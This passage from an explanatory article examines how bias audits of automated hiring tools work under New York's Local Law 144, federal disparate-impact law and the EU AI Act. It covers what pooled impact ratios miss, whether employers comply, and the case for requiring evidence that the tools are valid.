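For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose Brackwater has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if Brackwater interviews the fifty highest scorers, they could still be 34 men and 16 women, a ratio of 0.47.

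An employer that selected applicants by lottery would do well on the audit if it had enough applicants. Every group's selection rate would be about the same, so the ratio would be close to 1.0, even though a lottery measures nothing about the applicants. In a small draw, a lottery could look biased by chance. If Brackwater drew 50 names from its 500 men and 500 women, the ratio would fall below 0.8 nearly half the time, because a split of 28 to 22 is enough.

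Gaming can also improve the ratio. Suppose Brackwater selected everyone whose résumé named a ticketing program, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women did so. The ratio for women would be 0.67. If applicants then learned the rule and added the line until 425 men and 425 women had it, the ratio would rise to 1.0. The line's correlation with ability could have dropped from 0.40 to 0.14, as in the earlier example, but the audit would record only the better ratio.

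### Whether employers comply

Few employers seem to publish these audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, doesn't use such tools, or has decided that a human makes the real decision.

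The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

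The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so stricter enforcement could make more employers publish impact ratios. It would not produce more evidence about validity.

### Proof of job-relatedness in federal law

US federal law can require evidence that a selection practice is valid, but only after a disparity appears. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Under its disparate-impact provisions, a selection practice that disadvantages one of these groups can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend it to. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

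The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the Guidelines' "four-fifths rule", an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can then change the procedure or validate it. To validate it, the employer can present evidence of criterion validity, or of construct validity if the trait matters for the job. The employer can also use content validation, showing that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a supervised fault-finding exercise might be for Brackwater.

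Under the Guidelines, a test's reputation or a vendor's promotional material is no substitute for evidence of validity, and a validity study can become out of date when the job or the labour market changes. Brackwater's records from before applicants learned about the 30 points would therefore be hard to defend as current evidence. But agencies do not usually ask for this evidence from an employer whose overall selection process has no adverse impact, so a firm that hired by lottery might never have to produce any.

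The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the enforcement plan behind that decision, citing the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

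In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Under the opinion's approach, the person suing would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. Some practices, such as school graduation requirements, would also be presumed job-related, according to the National Law Review. That presumption would reverse the approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate-impact liability. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a high school diploma requirement because the employer had not shown that it was related to the work.

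Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that on 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. The same day, the commission voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, as NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports. Rescinding the standards leaves liability under Title VII in place, so an employer facing a disparate-impact lawsuit may still have to prove job-relatedness as its defence, but it has less federal guidance on how to prove it and less reason to expect a federal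 investigation.

### Europe, the states and the courts

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring software more like a product that has to work safely. It classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Vendors must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and monitor the system's performance after they sell it. Employers must monitor the system while they use it and tell applicants about it.

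These duties apply whether or not a disparity has appeared, but a vendor could measure accuracy against the wrong label. The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, predicted costs accurately. The Act's data rules come closer to covering this problem because they require vendors to address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Brackwater's vendor would have to state that it treats closed tickets as a measure of good support work, and an auditor could then challenge that assumption.

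Under the original timetable, as given by Bommasani and colleagues, the duties for hiring systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers may not have to comply until after the original date.

Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and prohibits its discriminatory use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). California civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, let courts consider whether and how well an employer tested its system for bias. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

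Audits under New York's Local Law 144 cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, though lawsuits can address discrimination on those grounds. In one case, the EEOC accused a tutoring company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. An impact ratio for sex could easily have missed that age rule.

Age is also at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant is suing a software vendor over rejections by employers that used its tools. In 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. The court later granted preliminary certification of a nationwide group of applicants alleging age discrimination, as Barach (2026) notes in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. Certification lets other applicants join the case but does not decide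 whether the software discriminated. If vendors can be liable for what their tools do at many employers, they have a stronger reason to test those tools.

### What pooled figures can hide

Data from pymetrics, the vendor that assesses applicants with online games, show how much the result of a group audit depends on which recommendations are included in each ratio. The company's published audits combined many positions and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny under federal guidance. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the company's recommendations. They then calculated ratios for each position separately, counting a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

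| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White applicants | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Pooling jobs can hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White applicants apply for warehouse and finance jobs. The software recommends 60% of Black and 40% of White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants for the finance jobs. The pooled ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for each type of job is 0.67. Sarah Bana told Smith that this was roughly the pattern in the data.

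The positions with adverse impact received 25.9% of applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group for each position, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers excluded positions where too few did, so they expect their figures to understate the problem.

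Local Law 144 doesn't clearly require anyone to check each position separately. Vendors may supply data from several employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine all the data before calculating the ratios. An employer could therefore publish a reassuring figure that provides very little information about its own jobs.

A ratio below 0.8 justifies investigation but does not prove discrimination or show that the test is bad. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race and that training on firms' current employees adds to the disparity, but the study has no causal evidence for either.

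### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Employers' separate audits also can't show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. As a rough comparison, if each application independently had the average 41.8% chance of failing, about 3% of people would fail all four and about 0.02% would fail all ten.

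The vendor's design explains part of this. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer, so an applicant could get the same score from two companies. More often the models were different but used the same record of how the person had played. The vendor kept that record for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect a person's applications to several employers during that time.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether applying more widely would help by having 495 models score a random sample of applicants. All 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also limited the choice to models linked by shared applicants. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

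Sharing a vendor may not cause all of the excess. Some people may have failed repeatedly because they were weak candidates, whom separate employers using good tests would also have rejected. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the applications were designed to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that could lead separate employers to the same decision. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences between applicants.

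Validity matters more when firms share a vendor. An able applicant rejected because of one firm's poor proxy can apply elsewhere, but if hundreds of firms use the same proxy, the applicant may be rejected repeatedly for the same reason. Comparing selection rates between groups won't reveal this error if it is equally common in every group.

### Whether the law should require more than group ratios

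Hiring laws can reasonably require auditors to check only group disparities. An employer may have no commercial reason to protect the people discrimination harms, but it already has a reason to fix a score that picks bad workers, because they cost it money. Anyone with selection records and group data can also check the disparity ratios. Testing a score's validity takes far more evidence. Brackwater would need decades of recruits to detect that its score had lost half its correlation with performance.

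Requiring validation could also put employers off testing. According to the National Law Review, the Guidelines' validation requirements have long made testing programmes costly and hard to defend. An employer could replace a structured test with unstructured interviews, which predict performance less well and fall outside Local Law 144 because they are not automated.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that employers will notice bad scores. They see how their recruits perform but not how the people they rejected would have performed, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on those they rejected. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the right question about any screening device comes from civil rights law: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A ratio of 0.7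 can result from a test of skills the job needs or from an arbitrary hurdle, and only evidence about the job can show which.

Some failures would not show up in a ratio of selection rates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app made the same mistake with everyone, every group would have the same selection rate.

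More detailed bias audits would not fix this. Barach proposes changing the details in an application that reveal a protected characteristic, rescoring it, and flagging the decision if the result changes. In a test on US census data, reviewing 5% of decisions with this method found 55% of the people harmed by those details, compared with 6% when reviewers used group membership instead. The test favors the method because it defines harm by the same change the method looks for. The method also misses any proxy the auditor fails to list, and it would not detect a score that was equally wrong about everyone.

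The cost of full validation is a good reason not to require it of every small employer, but it doesn't justify requiring no evidence of validity. A vendor can check whether its tool scores the same person consistently and ranks a clearly better résumé above a worse one. These checks require no data on job performance, and the vendor can do them once for all its clients. The law could require vendors to publish the results and pool performance data from clients with similar jobs, and require employers to publish impact ratios for each position. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that legislators consider giving independent researchers access to vendors' data, as the EU already does for large online platforms.

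Even with those measures, only employers could find out how the applicants they reject would have performed. Bana advises them to let a random subset of applicants past the filter and see how they do, and to repeat this regularly because the work may change faster than the algorithm. Local Law 144 doesn't require this, even of an employer that rejects thousands of people a year by score.
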